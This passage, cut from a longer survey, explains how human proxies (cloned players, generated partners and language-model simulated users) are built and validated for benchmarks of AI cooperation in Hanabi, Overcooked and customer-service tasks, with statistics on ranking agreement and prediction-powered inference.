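The two-player proxies score almost as well as the people in the recordings, who averaged 23.1, but the three-player proxies score about two points below people.

Good players often disagree about what to do, so the 37% of moves that a proxy with 63% accuracy fails to predict may still resemble a person's. The person's move was one of the proxy's two most likely choices 82% of the time, and one of its four most likely 95% of the time. Practice made the two-player proxies less accurate at predicting people's moves than their clones had been, by 3 and 8 percentage points.

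Dizdarević and colleagues also compared general habits. When hints were available, people in the two-player games gave one on 47% of turns, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. This is a weak test, because a proxy could hint as often as people do but use hints to convey different things. The researchers also went through one game move by move and judged that the proxy had followed the players' conventions 88% of the time. They thought most of its errors looked human, such as applying a convention where it didn't quite fit.

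### How the challenge works

Dizdarević and colleagues run the proxies on their own server instead of releasing them, and a team's agent plays with them over the internet. The team must register its evaluation in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each version of Hanabi it enters. This makes it harder to test many versions of an agent and report only the best. The organisers then publish the agent's mean and median scores.

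Teams can train with 3,079 recorded games, made up of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The rest of the recordings remain private.

An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts people's moves in games it has not seen. The agent receives the true history of the game before each prediction, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones.

The first two-player leaderboard shows how different the two tests are. A lower prediction loss is better.

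| Agent | How it learned | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | Without human data | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | By playing with a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | With varied self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | By self-play that avoids arbitrary conventions | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
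| Regularised clone | By the same method as the proxies, from the released games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | Without human data | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Behaviour cloning | From the released games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The simple clone predicted people's moves best but played worst. In the prediction test it always saw a history that people had produced, but in play the history it saw included its own mistakes. The best response to a clone was a good partner but a very poor predictor of people's moves. A benchmark therefore can't replace games with a prediction test, even though the prediction test is cheaper.

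Other-Play's median is five points higher than its mean, which suggests that it usually coordinated fairly well but sometimes failed completely. Its mean is within 0.1 points of Fictitious Co-Play's. That gap is too small to rank the two, because with scores between 0 and 25, the standard error of a mean over 1,000 games can be as high as 0.4. Off-Belief Learning's lead of 1.6 points is much too large to be due to the luck of the cards. But each agent played with only two proxies, both trained on the same recordings, and more games with them wouldn't show how it would do with a different kind of player.

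Dizdarević and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, in 100 games. It averaged 5.43 points without a description of the players' conventions and 9.91 with one. These scores are weak evidence about today's language models, but they show how much an agent can gain with these proxies from knowing the right conventions.

### Why most of the data stays private

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a clone that had learned from the full set of recordings. This best response averaged 22.59 points with the two-player proxies, compared with 22.76 for the proxies themselves. The same method scored 19.41 when the clone had learned from only the small released set, so the extra data added about three points. In the three-player game, the full data raised the score from 11.89 to 18.80.

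If every team had all the recordings, a method from 2019 would nearly reach the proxies' own score in two-player games, leaving the benchmark little room to distinguish better agents. Releasing the proxies would be worse, because teams could train with the test partners. A high score would then show that an agent had adapted to these particular proxies, but would be weak evidence that it could work with anyone else. Withholding both lets the organisers test how much an agent can learn with little or no human data.

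The protection isn't complete, because the games come from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. For *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) downloaded the records of the site's 1,500 most recent standard two-player games through a public interface. A team could collect games the same way, so the limit on data depends partly on teams' honesty.

### Whose habits the proxies copy

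Players on hanab.live share a published set of strategies, the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this still leaves plenty of variety, since players learn different techniques from the set and combine them differently. But a family that plays Hanabi at home may know none of these conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes games from this community as taught play, which may differ from typical human play.

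The recordings also favour games that went well. The released two-player games all scored at least 13 points, with an average of 23.4. Fukushima and Puphal compared them with 425 other completed games from the same site, which averaged 18.5. About a fifth of those games scored below 13. The full training set includes some scores below 13, but its average is also about 23. The proxies may therefore play more reliably than many real players, and an agent that copes badly with a partner's mistakes could score better with proxies than with people.

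Artificial players that imitate people may also lack rare conventions. In a "finesse", a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card that no hint has described. Based only on the facts of the game, the cards that people played after such hints had a 70% chance of failing, but only 6% failed, because the players understood what the hint meant.

Fukushima and Puphal trained a simple clone on 1,700 of the released games to see whether it would learn such conventions. It learned the common habit of playing a card straight after a colour hint. But when it played a different card from the one hinted at, it did no better than would be expected from the literal facts.

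The choice of test partner may partly explain this. The clone played very badly with itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with an Off-Belief agent, which seldom takes part in this kind of exchange. A person who expected finesses might also have misread that agent's hints. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games. In the same study, clones of an Off-Belief agent copied its conventions more faithfully as the number of training games rose from 1,858 to 20,000, so the proxies may have learned some conventions that the clone trained on fewer games missed.

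Finally, recordings of people playing together can't show how people would treat an unfamiliar machine. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games that people had played with one of three artificial agents. Based on the literal facts alone, people took about the same risks with each agent. Yet between 14% and 34% of the cards they played failed, depending on the agent. Results were worst with the agent that chose its hints without reasoning about what the person would do. People may have kept looking for hidden meaning in its hints.

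The challenge's proxies can respond to surprises to some extent, because they take the whole game so far into account. But they learned to do this from partners who knew the conventions and from copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation requires people to play with the proxies directly, so that researchers can compare these games with games between people.

### One proxy or many

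Even an accurate clone can fail to capture the differences between people. Suppose half the players in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and half always walk anticlockwise. A clone that sees only the current state of the kitchen may learn to choose each direction with probability one half at every step. It would then keep reversing direction, which none of the players do. If it always chose the more likely direction instead, it would represent only half of them.

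*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GAMMA, one of the methods in Kang and colleagues' comparison. One network, the encoder, compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that represents the player's style. A second network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers at the start of each game can produce partners with different styles, including blends of those in the recordings.

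Liang and colleagues trained agents with these partners, and the agents did better with real people. A benchmark could use the same technique for testing, but its designers would have to check that the new playing styles resemble those of real players.

Another approach is to adjust an agent's parameters until its play fits human data. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used an Overcooked proxy of this kind. The proxy's creators had tuned it with the cross-entropy method, which tries many settings, keeps those that fit best and looks for better ones nearby. The paper's agent did better than the alternatives with both this proxy and real people, in kitchens it had not seen in training.

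### Proxies for mixed-motive games

In Hanabi and Overcooked, everyone wants the team to score more, so extra practice makes a clone of a human player a better partner. In a mixed-motive game, where players' interests partly conflict, a human proxy also has to reproduce how people respond to others' selfishness, even when that response lowers their own score.

In a typical public goods game, four players each decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. Every token returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gets back 1.6 but the contributor gets only 0.4. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people usually start by contributing about half of their tokens, then slowly give less, without stopping altogether. A proxy that contributed the average amount in every round would get the total right but miss this decline. If people also adjust their contributions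 to what the others do, a proxy should too.

People's reactions to unfair treatment are harder to imitate. In the doorway game, a person whose partner never gives way may eventually push forward in protest, even though both then get nothing. If the recordings contain only pairs who took turns, a clone has no examples of this behaviour and may keep waiting. An agent that never gives way would then do better with the clone than with people. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that earlier research found cloned policies exploitable in general games.

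Reinforcement learning could make this worse. Pushing forward in protest earns 0 points and waiting earns 1, so training would discourage protest unless the protest soon changed the partner's behaviour. The penalty for departing from the cloned policy would preserve some protests, but only if the clone had learned to protest.

The researchers therefore need recordings of how people react to selfish partners. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. When a program imitates a single player, being able to ask that player about new situations gives no advantage in the worst case over cloning the player's recorded behavior, but it does when there are several players. Researchers could collect the recordings by having people play with agents that take more than their share.

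Some proxies already exist for games with conflicting interests, such as Bakhtin and colleagues' cloned Diplomacy players. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes "virtual human players" for an investment game that imitated how people played and how they voted on ways to share the proceeds. The votes are useful because they can reflect what people want from a rule as well as how they behave under it.

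*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that such proxies can work. In each round of its game, a planner divides a common pool among four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned resources grow, but if players keep too much, the pool runs out. The researchers recorded several hundred games under different rules, ranging from equal shares to shares proportional to what each player had last returned. They trained virtual players on these games, then used the virtual players to train an artificial planner.

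They then tested the planner and three fixed rules with 640 new people in groups of four. The virtual players closely predicted the human players' total gains, the inequality between them, how many kept receiving resources and how long the pool lasted. The predictions also held for the artificial planner, although its policy wasn't among the rules in the original recordings. Groups with this planner earned about 150% more than groups under the best fixed rule, and shared the gains more equally.

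This is a much simpler task than imitating a player in Clean Up. A virtual player only has to choose one amount per round. The agent under test was a planner that divided resources among the players, so it never competed with them for a share. Melting Pot's bots and Concordia's characters compete and bargain with the agents under test, but their designers didn't build them from recordings of people.

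## Checking whether an imitation can replace people in the test

Koster and colleagues gave their virtual players a more demanding test than most human proxies get. Researchers call a proxy "validated" after it passes any of several kinds of check, and a proxy can pass one kind but fail another.

### Three tests of a proxy

- Action prediction: does the proxy choose the moves that people choose in the same situations?
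- Score agreement: do agents earn about the same scores with the proxy as with people?
- Ranking agreement: does the proxy put agents in the same order as people do?

Dizdarević and colleagues reported how well their Hanabi proxies predict human players' actions. *SimulatorArena* (2025) looks at whether scores agree when a language model, rather than a person, plays the user of an AI assistant. In maths tutoring, for example, it checks whether the simulated student gets the right answer when the real student did.

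A benchmark exists mainly to compare agents, so it needs ranking agreement. Suppose three agents play with people and with two proxies:

| Partner | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 60 | 40 | |
| Proxy X | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Proxy Y | 62 | 66 | 45 | 10 |

Agents' scores with Proxy Y are much closer to their scores with people, but the wrong agent comes first. Proxy X halves every score but keeps the agents in the right order. If a benchmark is also used to show that an agent reaches some standard with people, such as 60 points, scores with the proxy need to match scores with people.

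A proxy can predict people's moves well and still rank agents wrongly, because a few moves can decide a game. Suppose a proxy for people in the Cramped Room kitchen predicts 98% of their moves, and the 2% it misses are those where a person steps aside for an agent that always takes the same route. This agent delivers soups when it plays with people, but it and the proxy block each other until time runs out. It could therefore rank first with people and last with the proxy.

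Research on search engines, where programs imitate people looking for information, shows that a simulator's realism can be only weakly related to how well it ranks systems. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared seven measures of realism with how well simulators ranked search systems. Across two datasets, the correlations were between 0.09 and 0.43 in size, although some reached 0.75 in one of the datasets. *AutoSim* (2026) gave its simulated users personas and had them rank 12 systems. They put about 55 of the 66 pairs in the same order as the official ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. But a version with no persona matched that ranking at least as well, so the accuracy didn't come from the human-like behaviour. Neither study took its reference ranking from live users.

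### How ZSC-Eval makes its test partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *ZSC-Eval* to match people's rankings without recordings of people. The toolkit builds test partners for Overcooked and a football game in three steps.

1. It generates candidates with different preferences. Each candidate earns the game's reward r plus bonuses or penalties for certain events, r + Σ wⱼφⱼ, where φⱼ records whether event j has happened and wⱼ is its weight. A weight of −20 on taking an onion from the dispenser produces a cook who avoids fetching onions, and a weight of +10 produces one who likes to. At most three events have a weight. A second agent trains alongside each candidate for the game's reward alone and becomes its approximate best response, meaning the policy that earns the most with that candidate.
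2. It selects up to 30 partners whose best responses differ. A cook who never fetches onions and a cook who only carries dishes behave differently, but both need someone to fetch onions, so testing an agent with both adds little. The toolkit counts the events in each best response and looks for a set of partners that gives the matrix of similarities between these counts a large determinant. For two best responses, with counts scaled to vectors θ₁ and θ₂ of length 1, the determinant is 1 − (θ₁·θ₂)². It is 0 if they have the same mix of events and 1 if they have none in common. The toolkit then adds less skilled, half-trained versions of the selected partners.
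3. It divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. Suppose an agent earns 45 points with a slow partner, where the best response earns 60, and 100 with a fast one, where the best response earns 200. Its results are 0.75 and 0.50, although its raw score was higher with the fast partner. The final score is the average of the middle half of these results.

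The toolkit assumes that rewards for events can describe the partners an agent will meet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to choose the events by hand and are unlikely to think of them all.

HSP, one of the training methods they tested, builds its training partners much as the toolkit builds its test partners. This could give HSP an unfair advantage, like the one Fictitious Co-Play had when Strouse and colleagues tested it with new self-play agents.

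### The comparison with people

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university and kept the data from 145. Each person played one-minute games with seven agents in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, in random order. The published rank correlations cover five of the seven training methods. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Kitchen | Agent tested | Rank with people | Rank with ZSC-Eval partners | Rank with human proxy | Rank with self-play agents |
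|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | HSP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | MEP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | *Correlation with people's ranking* | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | HSP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
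| | *Correlation with people's ranking* | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In both kitchens, ZSC-Eval's partners matched people at least as well as the alternatives did. They did better than the human proxy only in Counter Circuit, since the two gave exactly the same ranking in Coordination Ring.

### How little five agents can prove

The correlation in the table is Spearman's rank correlation:

r_s = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

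Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. With five agents, the formula becomes 1 − Σd²/20. If two agents with adjacent ranks swap places, each has a d of 1, so the correlation is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90.

Five agents can finish in 120 different orders. One matches people's order exactly and four differ from it only by swapping two neighbouring agents, so a random order has about a 4% chance (5 in 120) of scoring at least 0.90. It has about an 18% chance (21 in 120) of scoring at least 0.60.

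Even these figures make the test partners look better than they should, because self-play came last in every ranking, as it would in almost any sensible test. The other four agents can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those orders would score at least 0.90, so a random order would reach that score 17% of the time.

Rankings from human players may also differ between studies. In Counter Circuit, Biswas and colleagues' students did best with COLE, followed by MEP, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play. Wang and colleagues' participants did best with HSP, followed by Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and COLE. The correlation between these two rankings is −0.80. In a third study, by Liang and colleagues, people in this kitchen averaged 76 points with MEP and 26 with Fictitious Co-Play, which matches the order Biswas and colleagues found for that pair.

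Differences between the agents probably explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained their own versions of each method and simplified part of COLE to save time. A validation therefore applies to particular trained agents, and it should check whether a new group of people would rank those agents the same way.

### How many agents and kitchens a validation needs

If a proxy's ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with people's, an approximate 95% interval for the true correlation is tanh(arctanh(0.90) ± 1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3))), where n is the number of agents.

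| Agents ranked | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.79 to 0.95 |

Testing five agents can't show whether the proxy is excellent or nearly useless. About 20 agents are enough to rule out a poor proxy, and going from 20 to 30 adds little. Most of the 20 should be good agents that are hard to tell apart, because a few terrible ones would raise the correlation, as RandomBot did in the Hanabi study.

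The number of kitchens matters because a proxy can work in one and fail in another. The human proxy's correlation was 0.90 in Coordination Ring but only 0.60 in Counter Circuit. If a proxy ranks agents badly in a quarter of all kitchens, a check that uses two kitchens has a 56% chance (0.75²) of missing all the bad ones. That chance falls to 24% with five kitchens and 6% with ten.

A convincing validation would therefore need about 20 agents and ten kitchens. At the rates Zhang and colleagues paid, with five new agents and a reference agent in each batch, this would cost about $16,000 in pay. Testing 100 submissions directly with people in two kitchens would cost the same, so validating a proxy saves money only if the benchmark uses it for many submissions.

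### Language models as simulated people

A language model can play a person without new recordings, which makes it an attractive substitute in tasks that involve conversation. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by rerunning 12 classic human-subject experiments with language models as the participants. They ran each of ten models in four ways: with no instructions about who it was, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with details such as an age and occupation, and with a whole life story.

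They measured whether the models reproduced the size of the effects found in people. Their score is the product of two numbers. The first is the correlation between the human and simulated effects, which shows whether the same effects are large in both. The second shows how closely the simulated effects match the human ones in average and spread. If three effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in people but 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the model, the average and spread match exactly but the correlation is −1.

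The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.265. A perfect repeat of the experiments with new people would score about 0.93, because human results vary by chance. The models often got the overall scale roughly right, but the correlation never exceeded 0.31. They tended to produce more extreme effects than people did, and did not reliably predict which effects would be larger. This is a bad sign for using them in a benchmark, which has to show which agent people would do better with.

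Liu and colleagues also measured how often models and people supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Agreement was lowest in the experiments based on game theory, which are the closest to a cooperation benchmark. Personal details improved agreement for nine of the ten models, but a life story brought no reliable further gain. Choosing a different model at random for each response, one possible way to imitate human variety, reduced agreement. Larger models in the study did no better, but most of the ten were their makers' smaller or cheaper models, so this finding may not extend to today's strongest ones.

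More direct evidence comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model usually plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that agents do substantially worse with simulated users trained on real conversations, which suggests that ordinary simulations overstate how well agents perform.

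Simulations don't always err in the same direction, however. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. An agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other speakers, so a benchmark that relied on them could miss the difficulties these speakers have with an agent.

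Rankings may be more reliable than scores when an imitation replaces people. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well language models handle other people's emotions, compared the rankings from two simulated users with a ranking based on people's choices between pairs of models. The correlations were 0.82 and 0.70. But the two models that people ranked first and second were in the middle of both simulated rankings, so a contest that used either simulated user would have picked the wrong winner.

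Each simulated user in EIBench also gave a higher score to the model it was built on. Existing checks may not catch this kind of bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made simulated users give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three evaluation suites detected it. Organisers can reduce the risk by using simulated users from several developers and checking whether any agent does much better with one of them than with the others.

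A simulated user can also break the test's rules, for example by revealing information too early or ending the conversation too soon. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checked for such failures and found that the most common one hardly affected the agent's reward. Organisers therefore need to check the conversations as well as the scores. Even a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly can behave unlike a person.

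### How a valid proxy stops being valid

A validation covers only the agents, people and situations included in it. New agents can lead people into situations that the recordings don't contain. Liang and colleagues built a kitchen in which cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. Suppose the people in the recordings made only onion soup, and so did every agent in the validation. A new agent then starts a tomato soup. A person would probably notice and fetch another tomato, but the proxy may add an onion. The new agent would then score badly because the recordings used to build the proxy contained no tomato soup.

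People also change as they play. In Liang and colleagues' study with 80 people, about half of whom described themselves as Overcooked novices, scores rose over the session. Such learning can change how agents rank as well as how they score. A rigid but predictable agent may do badly in a person's first game and well in the tenth, once the person has learned how it plays. Testing with a proxy that matches people's first games would then rank this agent too low for anyone who plays with it regularly.

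Finally, developers can tune their agents to the proxy, even if the organisers keep it secret. Liang and colleagues compared their own agent, which had trained with varied partners, to one that had trained with a cloned human player. The test proxy was a separate clone, made from recordings that neither agent had trained on. Their own agent had no great advantage with this proxy, but with people in Counter Circuit it averaged 91 points to the clone-trained agent's 54, a difference of almost two soups. In the tomato kitchen the gap was only 93 to 85 and not statistically significant. Although the clone-trained agent had not trained with the test proxy, its training partner was made by the same method from the same kind of recordings.

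### A procedure for testing the proxy again

The organisers should publish what counts as failure before they collect any data, or they may be tempted to accept a failed proxy because they have paid for it. A reasonable procedure has four steps.

1. Choose 20 agents, including the current leaders, agents from any new training methods, and the benchmark's usual reference agent. Add one decoy, an agent that the organisers have trained with a clone of human players.
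2. Have each agent play with people and with the proxy in the same ten kitchens. Give people as much practice as the benchmark's claim assumes.
3. Check that people's ranking is reliable. Split the participants into two random halves and calculate the rank correlation h between the halves' rankings. The reliability of the full ranking is about 2h/(1 + h), and even a perfect proxy would have an average correlation with it of only about the square root of that. If h is 0.8, the limit is 0.94. If h is lower, the organisers should recruit more people before they judge the proxy.
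4. Compare the proxy's results with people's and apply the rules for failure.

The proxy fails if any of the following is true:

- The lower end of the 95% interval for its rank correlation with people, averaged over the kitchens, is below 0.7.
- In any kitchen, the agent that does best with people is outside the proxy's top five, and a second group of people confirms the result.
- The decoy's lead over the reference agent is at least 20 points, or one soup, larger with the proxy than with people.

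These thresholds are judgement calls. At a true correlation of 0.7, the proxy orders roughly three in four pairs of agents as people do, and a benchmark that did worse would be hard to defend as a guide to play with people. With 20 agents, the proxy needs a measured correlation of about 0.88 to pass. The rule about the best agent protects the result that benchmark users care about most, and the decoy shows whether developers could gain by tuning.

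The organisers should repeat the procedure once a year, and sooner if a new kind of agent ranks first or the game changes. If the proxy is a language model, a new version of the model counts as a new proxy. When a proxy fails, the scores remain valid as results with that proxy, but the organisers should stop presenting them as evidence about people. They can use the new games with people to train a better proxy, but they then need different agents and different people to test it.

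## Combining agents, imitations and people in one protocol

A human proxy that isn't good enough to replace people can still help organisers decide which agents people should play with. A benchmark could use it in a protocol with three stages:

1. Every entry plays with a varied set of other agents, and the weakest drop out.
2. The survivors play with human proxies, and the best become finalists.
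3. People play with the finalists and with a random sample of the entries that dropped out earlier.

Games with agents and proxies cost almost nothing, so the first two stages can handle many entries. These stages only select the entries that people will play with, and claims about people must be based on the third stage. A proxy used this way therefore needs less validation than one that replaces people. It can wrongly exclude a good entry from the third stage, but the random sample shows roughly how often that happens.

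### Why people should play with some rejected entries

Suppose an agent in the Coordination Ring kitchen waits to see which way its partner walks, then follows. People find it easy to work with. But many of the other agents also wait, so neither cook moves when they are paired, and the agent is eliminated in the first stage. If people play only with finalists, the organisers will never discover this mistake. The screening may even look successful, because the finalists do well with people and nobody knows how the eliminated agents would have done.

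A contest that advanced only the cross-play winner would have rejected E3T, the agent that scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' Overcooked study.

The organisers should choose the rejected entries at random. If they pick the ones that look most interesting, they may find a good agent, but they can't use the result to estimate how many good agents are among the rest.

Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people. In their planned study, 100 participants will play alone and with each of four types of agent, whatever the type's cross-play rank. The study will use ten trained agents of each type. A contest with dozens of entries may not be able to test them all with people, but it can still test a sample.

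### Three tiers of evaluation

Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation for AI systems in general, which resemble the stages of this protocol.

| Tier | Its purpose | Closest stage of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone benchmarks | Fast, cheap screening for basic capability | Games with other agents |
| Surrogates for human-AI teams | Quick improvement of how a system collaborates, at moderate cost | Games with human proxies |
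| Teams with real participants | Full validity, for systems close to deployment or to set a baseline in a new field | Games with people |

The biggest difference is in the first row. A standalone benchmark tests a system by itself, so a system could pass without ever working with a partner. The protocol tests cooperation from the start, though at first only with other agents.

The two schemes also choose systems for human testing differently. Kulveit and colleagues mainly look at how close a system is to deployment, which makes sense for a company developing a product. Contest entries may never be deployed, so the protocol selects them by their results instead. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest starting with simple tests and saving complex ones for systems that show promise. Without a random sample of the other systems, this approach could miss the agent that waits for its partner.

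They would use surrogates mainly for screening and early development, because simulated people probably underrepresent real users' biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. The protocol follows this advice, but it can also use proxy games to make the human results more precise.

### Correcting many proxy runs with a few human sessions

Suppose an agent averages 60 points over 10,000 games with a proxy. People then play 50 sessions with the agent. For each session, the organisers also record the score the proxy predicts under the same conditions, such as the same kitchen and starting position. People average 78 points, and the proxy's predictions average 64.

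Under the conditions in the people's sessions, the proxy averaged 64 and the people averaged 78, so the proxy's predictions are 14 points too low on average. Adding 14 to the proxy's overall average of 60 gives a corrected estimate of 74. This is lower than 78 because the people's sessions happened to have slightly easier conditions than usual, which the organisers can tell from the proxy's higher average under those conditions.

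This method is called prediction-powered inference. In Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the estimate has this form:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here n is the number of matched sessions, Yᵢ is the person's result in session i, and fᵢ is the proxy's prediction for it. N is the number of other proxy runs, with results f̃ⱼ. If the conditions in the matched sessions and the other proxy runs come from the same distribution, the proxy's average error cancels out, so the expected value of the estimate is the true average with people, even if the proxy is badly biased.

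The proxy runs and the matched sessions are separate samples, so their variances add up:

Var(θ̂) = σ_f²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n

σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human results and the proxy's predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them. With enough proxy runs, the first term almost disappears. The second is the variance of the human-minus-proxy difference, divided by the number of matched sessions.

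A poor proxy can make this estimate less precise than the human average alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this happens when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the human results. If the predictions and the human results have equal standard deviations, the correction helps only when their correlation is above 0.5.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight λ on the proxy's contribution:

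θ̂_λ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Ȳ is the people's average, f̄_N is the proxy's average over the many other runs, and f̄_n is its average over the matched sessions. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the proxy, and with λ = 1 it is the plain correction. Its variance is

σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_f²(1/N + 1/n) − 2λρσ_Yσ_f/n

To find the best λ, we set the derivative with respect to λ to zero. This gives λ = (ρσ_Y/σ_f) × N/(N + n), and the variance becomes

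(σ_Y²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

When N is much larger than n, the last factor is close to 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the required number of human sessions to about 51%, while a correlation of 0.3 cuts it only to about 91%.

The table shows how many matched sessions give the same precision as 100 human sessions without a proxy. These counts hold if proxy runs are unlimited and, for the plain correction, if σ_Y and σ_f are equal.

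| Correlation | Sessions needed, plain correction | Sessions needed, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The saving depends on having many more proxy runs than human sessions. If the correlation is 0.7 and there are only as many proxy runs as human sessions, the organisers would still need about 76% of the original sessions.

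We can also express the gain as an effective sample size, which *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) calculates from the variance of the corrected estimate. With a correlation of 0.7 and 10,000 proxy runs, 58 human sessions give the same precision as about 113 human sessions without proxy runs.

The organisers have to estimate λ from the matched sessions, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when there are few sessions, this error can make the tuned estimate worse than the human average. For normally distributed scores and unlimited proxy runs, tuning helps only if ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2). The correlation therefore has to exceed 0.32 with 12 sessions and 0.13 with 58.

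### What the correlation measures

A proxy can rank agents almost perfectly and still be of little use for this correction. The formula's ρ is the correlation across individual sessions with the same agent, which the rank correlation used to validate a proxy doesn't measure because it uses only each agent's average.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used an earlier form of this correction to combine automatic scores with human judgements of computer-written text. In a question-answering task, the automatic scores matched human judgements well in comparisons of whole systems, but the correlation across the answers of one system was only 0.31.

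In a game, the proxy can predict differences between sessions only from conditions that vary and that the organisers know, such as the kitchen, the order of the cards or the person's score in a practice round. If everyone plays with an agent in the same kitchen from the same starting position, and the organisers know nothing about the players, the proxy has no basis for predicting who will do better, and the correlation is zero.

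Luck also limits the correlation. If half the variance in people's scores comes from things nobody could predict, even a perfect proxy can't reach a correlation above 0.71, so saving half the sessions would be a very good result.

When the same people play with both agents being compared, Chen and colleagues' formula instead uses the correlation between the human and predicted *differences* in score. Suppose a proxy predicts from the practice round that skilled people will score higher with both agents. This helps it predict each score but may not help much in predicting the difference, because skill raises both scores. The organisers should use the correlation between differences to plan such a comparison.

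### How much the correction has saved

The savings in practice have mostly been small. Chaganty and colleagues reduced their costs by only 7% to 13%. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes a similar combination for social science, with human responses as the gold standard and language-model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, combined with 100,000 simulated ones, were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the human and simulated decisions. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

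Far larger reductions in data are possible when a method can remove much of the luck. In poker, *AIVAT* (2016) corrects for lucky cards and for random choices by players whose strategies are known, and reaches the same statistical significance with a tenth of the data. It doesn't need a model of how people play, so a benchmark could use the same idea for card games like Hanabi.

Even a modest gain may be worthwhile, because simulated results are cheap. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, work through an invented example with a budget of $5,000, where a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best plan uses 970 people and spends $150 on predictions. Its standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people and no predictions. But the predictions in this example are strongly correlated with the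 outcomes by design, so organisers should run a pilot to check how good their own proxy is.

The pilot needs real people because basing sample sizes on simulated people can make the main study too small. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that simulated people exaggerated the effects of experiments. In most of its studies, detecting the effects seen in real participants would take 21 to 145 people per condition, but sample sizes based on one set of simulations would have been only 3 to 20.

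### When the correction goes wrong

The corrected estimate depends on several assumptions about the matched sessions:

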